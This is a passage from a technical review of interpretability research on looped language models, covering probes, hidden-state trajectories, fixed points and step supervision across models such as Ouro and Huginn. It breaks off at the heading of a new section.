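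They first used Ouro's final output as the target for every layer. Layers in the same position in different iterations, such as layer 10 in the second and third, were not especially similar, though they might be expected to be if the model repeated one program. Their average similarity was 0.676, compared with 0.711 for all pairs of layers. Similarity depended on how far apart two layers were in the whole run of 192, so by this measure Ouro looks like one deep network.

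The result changed when the target was the end of each layer's own iteration. By this measure, both models look like they repeat the same program. Matrices for the same layer in different iterations had an average similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.716 for different layers. In Huginn, the matrices for iterations 8 and 12 were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.9991, while misaligning them by one iteration reduced the similarity to 0.43.

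The two results are compatible. Suppose a model follows one link per iteration on a ring. Changing its current node always has the same kind of effect on the next node, but the effect on the final answer depends on how many links remain. So even if the model repeated the same step perfectly, its iterations would look different when measured by their effect on the final output.

The similarity between iterations is weaker evidence for an algorithm than it first appears. The matrices will be similar if the model applies one operation to a series of new results, but by Zhang and colleagues' argument about fixed points, they will also be similar if the state has stopped changing. In Ouro, the similarity was highest between iterations 3 and 4, at 0.988, when most predictions had already settled. In Huginn, iterations 8 and 12 come well after the answer to an easy question becomes readable, although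 Geiping and colleagues found that on some tokens Huginn's state keeps orbiting instead of coming to rest. Comparing the iterations in which an intermediate result first appears would be more informative.

### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* probed a version of Ouro, further trained with reinforcement learning, as it wrote out its reasoning on logic puzzles. A linear probe on the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of that reasoning predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. This test used only texts that had not yet stated an answer. Predictions based on the model's confidence in the tokens it had written had an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

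This result concerns correctness rather than the steps of an algorithm. A probe can predict failure by detecting that a question is hard, without finding any intermediate result. On 1,164 further questions, the hidden states alone reached 0.683, while token confidence combined with simple facts about the question, such as proof length, reached 0.681.

Difficulty does not fully explain the probe's results, because the probe also ranked the correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question in 74 per cent of 73 pairs. But a simple classifier given only the words scored 75 per cent. The probe's success also came mainly from pairs in which the wrong answer would arrive first. The probe may therefore have detected that the model was reaching a conclusion too early, which does not require tracking the logic.

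In the same work, the ranking probes described earlier give better evidence about iterations. These probes are used to pick the best of several finished answers, and guessing succeeds 28 per cent of the time. At layer 8, accuracy rose from 40 per cent in the first iteration to 56 in the second and 63 in the third. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 33 to 42 per cent, which the author could not explain. The first iteration's score falls within that range, so that iteration contained very little usable information. In Huginn, accuracy rose more slowly, from 33 to 44 per cent over eight iterations.

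Probes transferred better from Ouro's fourth iteration to its first than from the first to the fourth. A probe trained on the first iteration lost 11 to 21 percentage points when applied to the fourth. At layers 16 and 24, a probe trained on the fourth iteration did about as well on the first as a probe trained on the first. In the author's explanation, all four iterations store the information in much the same form, but the first stores it so weakly that a probe trained on it learns the form poorly. This suggests that Ouro refines one shared representation, at least of how good an answer is.

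### Do later iterations make knowledge easier to read?

In *Loop as a Bridge*, by contrast, probes on Ouro slowly got worse with more iterations, while the model's written judgements improved. Chen, Liu and Shao ran the model with one to eight iterations, asked it to judge whether answers were safe and whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and trained linear probes to make the same judgements from a layer 80 per cent of the way through the stack. The gap between the two therefore narrowed partly because the hidden state became harder to read with a linear probe.

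The number of iterations may explain some of the conflict with the rising accuracy of the ranking probes. Ouro was trained with four iterations, but Chen, Liu and Shao tested up to eight. *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, a set of unreviewed working files, reports that the smaller Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K rises from 20 per cent with one iteration to 63, 76 and 79 per cent with two, three and four, then falls to 71 per cent with eight and 2 per cent with 20. The model may therefore be getting worse at the task during iterations 5 to 8. The choice of layer may also matter, because the ranking probes improved most at early layers, which had little information in the first iteration, whereas a layer near the end of the stack may have most of it from the start.

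Chen, Liu and Shao also tested whether Ouro could detect changes to its own state. They added a vector for one of 50 concepts during one iteration, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about. Ouro could usually identify the concept only when they added the vector in the final iteration. They conclude that Ouro takes in the meaning of its internal states mainly in the last iteration and does not monitor them throughout.

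But an early injection might fail because later iterations remove it. Wang and Reid found evidence of such repair when they deleted information instead of adding it. Deleting a single concept in iteration 2 left all 42 answers they tested correct. When they deleted the ten directions that best described each state, only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct, while deleting ten random directions did little harm. So if a small change in one early iteration of Ouro has no effect, researchers can't conclude that the model doesn't use what it computed there.

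## Orbits, cycles and fixed points: what the shape of a trajectory shows

Researchers can also study how the hidden state moves from one iteration to the next without decoding anything from it. The state may settle at one point, circle through a region or drift steadily in one direction. These patterns are easy to find because the search requires no guess about the algorithm. But they are weak evidence for any particular algorithm until someone shows that positions along the path correspond to values in a computation.

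### Three kinds of path in Huginn

Huginn's state at each token has 5,280 numbers. To plot its path, Geiping and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They applied PCA to the states of all tokens in a text over all iterations, then plotted individual tokens' paths along the first six directions, two at a time.

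For many tokens, the path converged to a fixed point. For others, such as the token "3" in a maths question about a 3-egg omelette, it entered an orbit, which was visible in all three plots. Orbits also often appeared on words such as "makes" and "thinks", which determine the structure of the response. A few paths, such as the one for the word "wrong", drifted in a single direction. Geiping and colleagues call these sliders.

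The text around a token affected its path. Three identical dots in one text converged differently, and key parts of the question took longer to settle than most tokens. The random starting state had much less effect, since the same orbit, drift or fixed point appeared from several starting states.

Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits could serve a similar purpose to the periodic patterns that Nanda and colleagues observed in 2022 in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic. Such a model can store numbers as angles, like hours on a clock face. To add 9 to 5 modulo 12, it rotates the angle for 5 by nine hours, which gives 2. Geiping and colleagues also suggest that a slider could count iterations.

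They did not decode a number from an orbit or a count from a slider. The orbit also resembles a clock less than it appears to, because different numbers have different angles on the clock, while in Huginn the angle changes with the iteration even though the question stays the same. For the orbit to encode numbers, the angle at a given iteration would also have to depend on the numbers in the question.

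The plots can make a state that drifts while it circles appear to return to its starting point, just as a corkscrew seen from one end looks like a circle. They show only six of 5,280 directions, which may not include the one in which the state drifts.

Orbits also seem rare. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, classified the paths of all tokens in the GSM8K test questions over 128 iterations. Only about 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens did not converge. The share rose to 0.14 per cent with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues used for their orbit plots, which describes Huginn as a careful and thoughtful assistant. A prompt of the same length made of padding tokens gave 0.05 per cent, so length alone does not explain the increase.

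These percentages depend on the definition of convergence. Blayney and colleagues compared each state with the final one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a token as converged if the similarity was at least 0.95 in 90 per cent of the iterations. A small orbit can pass this test. If the orbit is a circle at right angles to the vector at its centre, it can pass with a radius of up to about 16 per cent of that vector's length. PCA plots magnify such an orbit to fill the frame. Blayney and colleagues chose their thresholds by eye and advise caution about the exact figures, but non-converging paths stayed rare under the other settings they tried.

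### A four-state cycle in a parity model

Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, went further and interpreted a cycle. They trained a looped transformer with a single-layer block to compute the parity of a bit string. The model used input injection, and they read its answer for an n-bit string from the state after iteration n. Trained on strings of up to 21 bits, the model was still perfectly accurate on 40-bit strings.

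While developing a method that divides a training example's influence on a prediction into a share for each iteration, Kaissis and colleagues found that this influence rose and fell every four iterations on the string 0101…. The hidden state at the answer token had the same period, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 between states four iterations apart. When they sorted the states into four groups, the model moved through the groups in a nearly fixed order.

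A serial method that reads one bit per iteration would produce such a cycle.

| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit read | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bits repeat every two iterations and the parity every four. Together they form four different pairs, which always occur in the same order.

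To test the proposed four-state circuit, Kaissis and colleagues replaced the model's output head with a lookup table, which they had filled in from a small set of alternating strings. They assigned the state at the readout iteration to the nearest of the four groups and looked up the parity for that group. On other alternating strings, including some longer than any in training, the table gave the right parity every time. On the 40-bit test set, it was right about 93 per cent of the time without refitting the groups.

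The lower figure is the better evidence. For alternating strings that start with 0, parity depends only on length, which equals the number of iterations before the readout. A model that ignored the bits and counted iterations modulo 4 would therefore pass the first test perfectly. On the 40-bit strings, that model would always end in the same group, so the table would always give the same answer and be right about half the time. An accuracy of 93 per cent means that the group depends on the bits.

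The model made no errors on the 40-bit strings, so the remaining 7 per cent shows that four groups leave out something the model's output head uses. The table also covers only the final state. Changing the state halfway through the run and checking whether the final parity flips would show whether earlier states affect the answer as the circuit predicts. Kaissis and colleagues limit their conclusion to specific types of problems and inputs.

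Kaissis and colleagues also suggest that a second model, a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, has an iteration counter, meaning that its state encodes how far the loop has progressed. On GSM8K, training examples had most of their influence on the last few iterations, whether the model ran for two iterations or 16. But this pattern could arise without a counter, because the method traces influence backwards from the output. If each iteration shrinks small differences, the influence shrinks with every iteration further back. A probe that could read the iteration number from the state would be more direct evidence.

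### A separate fixed point for every layer

A state that looks still at the end of each iteration can change a lot within the block. Suppose the state is a single number, the block's first layer adds 4, and its second layer halves the result. Starting from 0, the state after successive layers is 4, 2, 6, 3, 7, 3.5 and so on. The values after the first layer approach 8, and those after the second approach 4. A researcher who reads the state only at the end of each iteration would see it settle at 4 and miss that it keeps moving between 4 and 8 within the block.

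Blayney and colleagues prove that if any looped block reaches a fixed point, each of its layers does too. The layers can have different fixed points, in which case the state moves through the same cycle of points, layer by layer, in every iteration. In a Huginn orbit, by contrast, the state keeps changing from one iteration to the next.

They also prove that attention settles along with the state. For inputs of limited size, the change in a layer's attention pattern between two iterations is at most a constant times the change in the layer's input. In four looped language models run for eight iterations, each layer's attention was indeed most similar to its own attention in other iterations.

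The repeated cycle often resembles a whole ordinary language model rather than one step of an algorithm. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, then compared this profile with an ordinary model's. The correlation was 0.89 for a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model, and 0.47 for Ouro. Huginn showed no resemblance, with a correlation of −0.24.

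### Refining one answer or finishing early

Researchers interpret convergence in two ways. In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) see it as a sign that looped models approximate a fixed-point computation, in which each iteration refines the same answer. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats a fixed point as the end of the reasoning process. That interpretation would also fit an algorithm that has finished its last step.

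One model might follow a chain link by link, while another might predict the final node at once and keep predicting it with increasing confidence. Either can settle into a repeating cycle. Zhang and colleagues' argument about late iterations then applies, and we cannot tell from the cycle how the model arrived at its answer. The answer may also be wrong, since puzzle solvers can settle at false fixed points.

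Some evidence favours refinement, at least on ordinary text. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad built a model that makes an initial guess at its output and then solves for the fixed point. After training, the guess was so close to the fixed point that they could remove the solver with little loss. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller network to predict a looped model's final state from the prompt, then ran one ordinary iteration. Processing prompts this way lowered average benchmark scores by only 1.0 to 4.5 points.

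If a model can skip most of the path with so little loss in performance, many predictions probably don't depend on a long sequence of steps. But the replacement network may carry out several steps in its own layers, and an average can hide a few questions that need the full sequence.

Convergence can occur without any learned computation. When Blayney and colleagues tested 12-layer looped models with random weights, the state approached a fixed point under most arrangements of the normalisation layers if the models used input injection. Every arrangement was unstable without it. A fixed point in a trained model may therefore result from its architecture.

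### Why Huginn settles and Ouro drifts

Huang and colleagues report that Huginn's states approach fixed points and Ouro's do not. Blayney and colleagues found the same difference when they compared each state with the one after 128 iterations. Huginn's states quickly came close to that later state, while Ouro's kept drifting.

Huang and colleagues support their claim with a test of the keys and values, the vectors that later tokens retrieve from earlier ones through attention. A looped model normally stores a separate set for each iteration. If the state has settled, the last set should work for every iteration. Reusing the last set barely changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but Ouro's collapsed, even though Ouro ran for only the four iterations it was trained with.

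The orbits in Huginn do not contradict this, because they are rare and because Huang and colleagues count approximately stationary states as fixed points. They treat a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2 per cent in every remaining iteration. By this measure, tokens in the same text converge after different numbers of iterations, and a later token can converge before an earlier one.

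The evidence on Ouro is harder to reconcile. Blayney and colleagues also found that the difference between Ouro's successive states becomes small, and Wang and Reid found that its top prediction rarely changed after the third iteration. But if every step is 1 per cent of the state's length and all steps point the same way, 100 iterations move the state by its own length. The top prediction can stay the same throughout if this drift hardly affects the output head's scores. Ouro's predictions could therefore be stable even if its state never reaches a fixed point.

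Training probably explains much of the difference. Huang and colleagues trained looped models with a fixed five iterations, then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25 per cent when gradients had flowed back through all five training iterations, but by at most 2 per cent when they had flowed back through only the last two. Huginn's training also limited gradients to the last few iterations, and it varied the number of iterations, whereas Ouro's used a fixed number. Ouro also lacks input injection. None of these differences concerns the algorithm that either model runs.

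### Step lengths and turning angles

*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) describes a path by the length of each step and the angle between consecutive steps. Unlike a PCA plot, these measures use all dimensions of the state. The table shows their values for four idealised paths, and its last column gives the size of the change from one step to the next.

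| Path | Step length | Cosine between consecutive steps | Change between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line to a fixed point | Shrinks to 0 | 1 | Shrinks to 0 |
| Circular orbit, six iterations per turn | Constant | 0.5 | As long as a step |
| Slider | Constant | 1 | 0 |
| Flip between two points | Constant | −1 | Twice as long as a step |

Pappone and colleagues used a 12-layer transformer with three loops, one over layer 4, one over layers 5 and 6, and one over layer 7. Within each loop, the steps became much shorter over 5 to 10 iterations. Late in training, the cosine between consecutive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, so each step turned by roughly 50 to 60 degrees from the last. They interpret this as a spiral of small refinements around a nearby representation.

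The state moved much further between loops than in an average step within a loop. The paper concludes that the model makes fine adjustments within loops and coarser changes between them. Part of the large jump may come from the fresh random noise that each loop adds to its input. A short step can also matter a great deal, because moving to the next node barely changes the whole vector if a model stores its current node in a small part of the state.

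They used the last column of the table to decide when to stop a loop. Stopping once the difference between consecutive steps stayed small for two iterations in a row cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds at their loosest threshold, with almost no loss of quality. A rule based on step length lost quality at loose thresholds. The new rule doesn't reliably detect a fixed point, though. A slider's steps are all the same, so the rule would stop the loop while the state was still moving.

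Pappone and colleagues describe their evidence as observational rather than mechanistic. It comes from one small model, and they averaged the measurements over tokens.

### Turning a pattern into a testable claim

An orbit may be part of a computation or just a slow oscillation that remains after the computation has finished. An oscillation that shrinks by 2 per cent per iteration takes about 228 iterations to fall to a hundredth of its original size, compared with about 44 for one that shrinks by 10 per cent. Park and Rusch (2026) prove in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* that a slow oscillation can also delay the rest of the state if the two are coupled.

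Park and Rusch tested this in two puzzle solvers, HRM and the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which stops when its state settles. Near a correct solution, HRM's state spiralled inwards, while FPRM's alternated from side to side. They halved or removed only the oscillating part of the state at one point in the run, then let the model continue. Without the oscillation, the rest of the state settled sooner, and FPRM's decoded answer did not change. But when they kept suppressing the alternation before FPRM's output had stabilised, its accuracy fell. Alternation can therefore be useful early in a run and unnecessary later.

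To investigate a pattern like Huginn's orbit on the "3" in the omelette question, a researcher should first confirm it in the full state rather than in a plot, by measuring how closely the state returns to an earlier position. The researcher should then run the same test on an untrained copy of the model. If the copy's state orbits in the same way, the pattern probably comes from the architecture.

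The researcher then has to state what a position on the orbit means and find inputs for which rival explanations make different predictions. In the parity model, the alternating string could not distinguish a running parity from a counter, but two other strings could.

| Input | Counter modulo 4 | Last bit and running parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0101… | Repeats every 4 iterations | Repeats every 4 iterations |
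| 1111… | Repeats every 4 iterations | Repeats every 2 iterations |
| 0000… | Repeats every 4 iterations | Stays in one state |

For the omelette question, the researcher could change the 3 to other numbers and compare the angles at the same iteration. If the orbit encodes the number, the angle should change regularly with the number and much less when only Claire's name changes. A decoder fitted to some questions should then predict the number from the angle in new questions, and do so more accurately than a decoder given only the iteration number.

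To test whether the model uses the angle, the researcher could rotate the state along the orbit to the angle for 4 and let the model continue. If it does, the answer should change to the one for a 4-egg omelette, and random changes of the same size should rarely produce that answer. Huginn's input injection may quickly restore the old angle, so the researcher may have to repeat the rotation at each iteration.

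The researcher should also remove the orbit at different iterations, as Park and Rusch did. If only early removal changes the answer, the later circling is probably a leftover. If removal never changes the answer, the orbit is probably a by-product, even if its angle closely follows the number.

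## Why iterations and algorithm steps rarely line up

In the trained models studied so far, step t of the algorithm reliably happened in iteration t only when the task was to compute running products and the model had as many iterations as there were items. In other cases, steps happened late, several in one iteration, or not at all. Each pattern can have several causes, so a mismatch is weak evidence that the model isn't running the algorithm. To find the cause, a researcher has to change something that should affect the pattern under only one explanation.

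### Any schedule that finishes in time

The training loss usually depends only on the output after the last iteration. Suppose a model has eight iterations to answer a four-hop question, and it makes the hops in order but can make several in one iteration. There are 330 ways to assign the hops to iterations, and only one puts each hop h in iteration h. All 330 have the same loss if their final answers are equally good.

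Accuracy on familiar problems doesn't determine which algorithm step each iteration runs, either. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) compared looped models with different numbers of iterations, all trained only on final answers. Accuracy levelled off at about two iterations on problems like those in training, but kept improving up to about 36 on unfamiliar ones. The training problems therefore did little to constrain how models with more iterations used them.

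Schedules with equal loss aren't equally likely. When models were trained on running products, they tended to settle on the slowest speed that met the deadline. A researcher can test whether the loss causes a mismatch by adding a loss on every step while keeping the architecture and iteration budget the same. If the model then puts each step in its own iteration and stays accurate, its block could have followed that schedule without the added loss. If it fails to learn, the schedule may be hard for the block, as it seemed to be when Zhang and colleagues released the items of a product one at a time.

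### Steps larger or smaller than a block

The ring models packed several hops into an iteration when they had few iterations. Models that multiplied rearrangements did the opposite, using two iterations for each item when they had twice as many iterations as items.

Reading the state after every layer can show whether the model made two hops in succession or a single jump. If a step takes two iterations, the state between them should contain a partial result, such as the link the model has selected but not yet followed.

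Training may not find a way to pack several steps into a block, even a large one. Sesodia and colleagues also trained a 16 × 2 model on the ring, with the same effective depth of 32 as their 2 × 16, 4 × 8 and 8 × 4 models. Those three each solved the task in at least four of five runs, but the 16 × 2 model never did. Lack of room is an unlikely reason, because at about two layers per hop, 16 layers could fit all eight hops of the longest walk a question requires. The learning rate may be the reason, since they tried this model at only one rate, and lowering the rate fixed the untied model's failure.

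### Another algorithm with the same answers

A probe may fail to find a step because the model never performs it. A network can count the ones in a bit string instead of updating a parity, or merge sets of reachable nodes instead of expanding a frontier.

A failed probe doesn't establish that the model runs a rival algorithm, because the probe would also fail if the value were present in a form it couldn't read. The researcher needs positive evidence for the rival algorithm, such as a value that only the rival computes, or errors on inputs that should be hard only for the rival.

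### Old and new values side by side

A program that overwrites a variable keeps only the latest value, but in the 4 × 8 ring models, nodes the walk had passed stayed readable for about two more iterations.

A list of everything readable after iteration 5 would then match no single step of the algorithm, even if the model works only from the newest node. The nodes would still first appear in the right order. To confirm that the older nodes are leftovers, a researcher can change the newest node and an older one separately. Only changing the newest node should affect the next hop. The experiments on stored facts covered the first half of this test, and replacing the furthest entity the model had reached did change the next entities.

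### A value the readout misses

A value can be stored at another token, in a form that a linear probe can't separate, or in a form that the output head can't decode. The last problem occurred in Huginn, where the two lenses gave conflicting results for the same layers.

Patching can reveal such a value without decoding it, because a model that uses the value should continue from the donor's version. One run of the 2 × 16 ring model would be a good one to test, because it answers eight-hop questions almost perfectly although hops 2 to 7 never become readable. Patching between rings showed no sign of a current node in this run, but the scoring could have missed one if the model didn't advance one hop per iteration.

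A more powerful probe is the other option, provided that the researcher compares it with the same probe on the embedded prompt.

### Runs that settle on different solutions

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) measured how much accuracy varies between training runs on binary addition with numbers longer than those in training. The standard deviation was 0.009 for ordinary transformers with 3 layers and 0.005 for those with 60. For looped models, it was 0.087 with 20 iterations and 0.122 when the number of iterations equaled the input length. The best looped runs handled much longer numbers than those in training, while others failed on numbers only slightly longer. The ordinary transformers all did badly on long inputs, which partly explains why their accuracy varied so little.

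Even the same random seed does not guarantee the same solution. Sesodia and colleagues report that runs with the same seed on two types of graphics processor diverged within a few hundred steps, and that some of the resulting looped models differed in the length of chain they could follow.

Averaging over runs can hide such differences, just as averaging over Sudoku puzzles hid sudden solutions. The researcher should apply the same probes to every run and report each run's results separately. A mismatch due to the task or the architecture should appear in nearly all runs.

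### Varying budgets and shortened gradients

Huginn was trained with varying numbers of iterations, and gradients passed through only the last eight. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why it shows so few steps. A model can't adjust its rate to finish on the last iteration if it has no information about how many there will be, but it can still work at a steady rate. The models that followed chains of stored facts advanced about two hops per iteration, even after training with varying numbers of iterations.

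Shortened gradients could also affect whether iterations match algorithm steps. If a run has 32 iterations and gradients flow through only the last eight, training treats the state after iteration 24 as fixed, so it can't directly reward an early iteration for storing a result that a late one needs. The early iterations still change because they share weights with the late ones, but only through updates meant to improve the last eight.

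Sesodia and colleagues gave each of their models one fixed budget, so their results can't separate the effect of the budget from the effect of shortening the gradients. To separate them, one could train the ring model four times, once for each combination of fixed or varying budget and full or shortened gradients, and apply the same probes to each model.

### From probe pattern to deciding test

| Probe pattern | Possible causes | Deciding test |
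|---|---|---|
| Steps in order, but all one iteration late | The first iteration prepares the input, or the first result is at another token | Probe the first iteration for prepared links, and probe other tokens |
| Two steps first readable in the same iteration | The block makes two steps in succession, or jumps two steps at once | Read the state after every layer |
| Several iterations without a new step | One step takes several iterations, or the readout misses some results | Probe for parts of a step, and probe other tokens |
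| Answer readable, intermediate steps never | Another algorithm, or a form the readout misses | Probe for values that only the rival computes, and patch in a different intermediate value |
| Several steps readable at once | Old values persist, or the model computes steps in parallel | Compare first appearances layer by layer, then change only the newest value |
| Steps move when the iteration budget changes | The loss leaves the schedule open | Retrain with a loss on every step |
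| Smooth progress on average, jumps in single cases | Runs or questions differ | Plot each run and question separately |
| Correct answers without a regular pace | Varying budgets or shortened gradients in training | Retrain with a fixed budget and full gradients |

### Step-by-step hints in neural algorithmic reasoning

Researchers can also try to remove the mismatch by training the network to follow the algorithm's steps. This has long been done in neural algorithmic reasoning, a field that trains networks to imitate textbook algorithms, by using hints that record the algorithm's state after each step. For bubble sort, a hint gives the current order of the items and the two being compared. The network applies one processor repeatedly and has to reproduce the next hint each time. It closely resembles a looped transformer, although its processor is usually a graph neural network.

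In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) compared networks trained with and without hints on insertion sort, which places one item at a time. They tested both on lists of 64 items and measured how much of the final output was in place after each iteration. Without hints, almost all of it was in place after the first few iterations. This strategy makes sense for a network that can compare many pairs of items at once, because an item's position depends only on how many others are smaller.

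The network trained with hints kept some of the sequential order, but its intermediate states were poorly connected to its output. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova applied the output decoder to those states, the results matched the final output much less well than the hint decoder's predictions did. They suggest that the network may learn the hints as a separate task. A researcher could therefore decode every step at the expected iteration from a network that doesn't use the steps to compute its answer.

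Hints also had mixed effects on accuracy. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, on inputs of size 64 for networks trained on sizes up to 16.

| Task | No hints | Hints | Hint-ReLIC | Modified network without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 68.5 | 32.1 | 95.2 | 90.7 |
| Binary search | 93.2 | 74.6 | 89.7 | 85.3 |
| Shortest paths from one node (Bellman–Ford) | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
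| Shortest paths between all nodes (Floyd–Warshall) | 40.8 | 46.5 | 72.2 | 42.2 |

Plain hints had the higher average on only six of the 18 tasks in the full comparison, and many of the differences were small. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023) introduces Hint-ReLIC, which uses hints to find different inputs for which the algorithm's next step is the same, then trains the network to predict that step identically. In bubble sort, for instance, changing an item that isn't being compared should not affect the prediction. The paper reports improvements of up to three times on larger inputs, so the usefulness of hints depends heavily on how training uses them.

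The last column shows the results when Rodionov and Prokhorenkova let the network feed its own intermediate predictions back to itself, as hint-trained networks do, but didn't grade those predictions. They also dropped position signals where the output didn't need them. This version beat plain hints on 14 of the 18 tasks. Its sorting score stayed between 89.7 and 91.1 per cent whether the number of iterations grew in proportion to the list's length or to its square. That steadiness fits a network that finishes early better than one that needs an iteration for each algorithm step.

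Zhang and colleagues' looped transformers, by contrast, learned a serial method without hints. The difference is probably partly due to the task, since comparing many pairs at once is easy, whereas multiplying a long series of rearrangements in parallel requires a scan or a special shortcut. The networks also differ in architecture, so training without hints doesn't by itself favour a parallel or a serial method.

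### Loop-aligned training

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning*, applied step supervision to a looped transformer. For the problem 3 × 2 + 6 ÷ 3, the model has to output 6 + 6 ÷ 3 after the first iteration, 6 + 2 after the second and 8 after the third. The loss is

L = L(answer) + λ L(steps),

where L(steps) averages the errors over all iterations and λ sets its weight. The number of iterations equals the number of steps in the problem.

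Yu and colleagues trained one three-layer block on arithmetic, the edit distance between two strings, and the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Within the training range, the looped models were almost perfect with or without supervision. On longer problems, the supervised model was clearly more accurate than the plain loop. Both looped models did much better than an ordinary transformer that wrote out its steps.

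The supervised steps were also easy to decode. For lists of 105 numbers, accuracy was close to 100 per cent on most tokens of the intermediate steps. These lists take 11 iterations, only one more than the longest lists in training, so the result doesn't show how reliable the decoded steps are on much longer lists. Each step covers ten numbers because Yu and colleagues wrote the solutions that way. Step supervision can therefore align a loop with whatever units its designers choose, even if they aren't the algorithm's standard steps.

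Yu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the steps and answers but did not test whether the answers depend on the steps. The problem Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found is perhaps less likely here, since the last supervised step is the answer. Patching an intermediate expression, for example replacing 6 + 2 with 6 + 5, would test this dependence directly.

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined step supervision with three other changes to a recurrent transformer. The model has to compute the values of variables that depend on each other, with all arithmetic modulo 23. Given x₇ = 20 and x₄₂ = 2, for example, it might compute x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂ = 22 and then use x₂₃ in further formulas. Training problems had up to 32 variables and test problems had up to 128. An answer counted as correct only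 if every variable was right. Altabaa and colleagues report perfect results on problems several times larger than those in training.

One of the other changes forces intermediate results into a fixed set of discrete symbols, so that each iteration receives them in the same format. DiscoLoop achieved something similar by mixing in an entity's embedding between iterations. A third change scales the number of iterations with the problem, and the last trains the model to correct its own errors. The main result comes from using all four changes together, so it doesn't show how much the supervision contributed.

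Deep supervision is a different technique, despite its name. It scores intermediate states against the final answer, as HRM's training does, so it encourages early guesses at the answer rather than steps of the algorithm. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that the reported gains came from tests on familiar problems at the training depth. Those tests don't show whether such models can use additional iterations to solve harder problems.

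*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) gives a theoretical construction of a looped transformer that simulates a general-purpose computer, performing one machine step per iteration. With four iterations per token, the written text records every fourth state, and the states in between exist only inside the loop. More iterations per token shorten both the text and the stretch of it that the model has to attend to.

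The construction assumes that the model starts with certain results already in memory. Zhou and Lu ran no experiments, but they conjecture that ordinary training on text would struggle to find such a solution when the number of iterations is large, because it doesn't supervise the hidden steps. They propose supervising selected states instead of all of them.

The models that learned steps without supervision are consistent with this conjecture. On running products, the loss covered every position, so the model had to output each intermediate result at some position, though not at any particular iteration. The ring models trained on questions of every length from 1 to 15 hops, so an intermediate node in one question was also the answer to a shorter one. Ordinary text rarely includes such a complete set of easier problems.

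### Latent thoughts along the sequence

Latent chain-of-thought models also reason without writing out their steps, but they loop over token positions instead of depth. The model produces a vector instead of a word, takes it as the next input and repeats this a fixed number of times before answering. Each vector keeps its own position, and later positions can still attend to it.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined CODI, a model of this kind that learns from a version of itself that writes out the steps. Their task repeatedly multiplies a number by the next input, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by 50. With two updates, the intermediate value was readable at all six latent thoughts. They also corrupted an early input and restored the original state at one thought. This recovered the answer in about 80 per cent of cases at the first thought,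 in about 70 per cent at the second (when they restored an earlier layer) and never at the later ones.

So the value was still readable at thoughts where restoring it no longer helped. This doesn't prove that the later copies were useless, because the answer could draw on the earlier thoughts, which still held the corrupted value. Looping over depth makes such tests cleaner in one respect, because each iteration replaces the old state at a position.

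CODI showed both intermediate values on tasks with three updates, but only the last one or two on tasks with four or more, including one with 31. Allowing up to 20 latent thoughts did not reliably lengthen the chain. When a prime number such as 41 replaced 50, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate value disappeared.

Liang and Pan explain this by how much information each update discards. Multiplying by 25 modulo 50 gives either 0 or 25, so the result depends only on whether the previous number was odd. Twenty-nine of the 49 possible multipliers lose information in this way, so the model can often do without the exact early values. With a prime modulus, no multiplier loses information, and the model has to carry the whole history forward. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary update tables.

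The rearrangements in the running-product tasks never lose information either, yet looped transformers learned to multiply long series of them. Those models were allowed more iterations for longer inputs and had to give an answer at every position, whereas CODI had a fixed number of thoughts, so the comparison doesn't show that looping over depth is better in general.

Supervision seems to matter even more for latent thoughts. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. When they graded only the answer, latent thoughts gave no advantage over answering directly, and most of the training signal reached the first thought. Performance recovered substantially when they replaced written steps with latent thoughts one at a time and kept training the model to predict the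 remaining steps.

Chen and colleagues also trained a decoder to reconstruct the written steps from the latent thoughts. The more fully it could recover a model's steps, the more accurate the model was. Liang and Pan's results are consistent with this. The late values were still readable after they removed the matching of hidden states between the two versions of CODI, but not after they also removed the training on written steps.

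### The standard of proof

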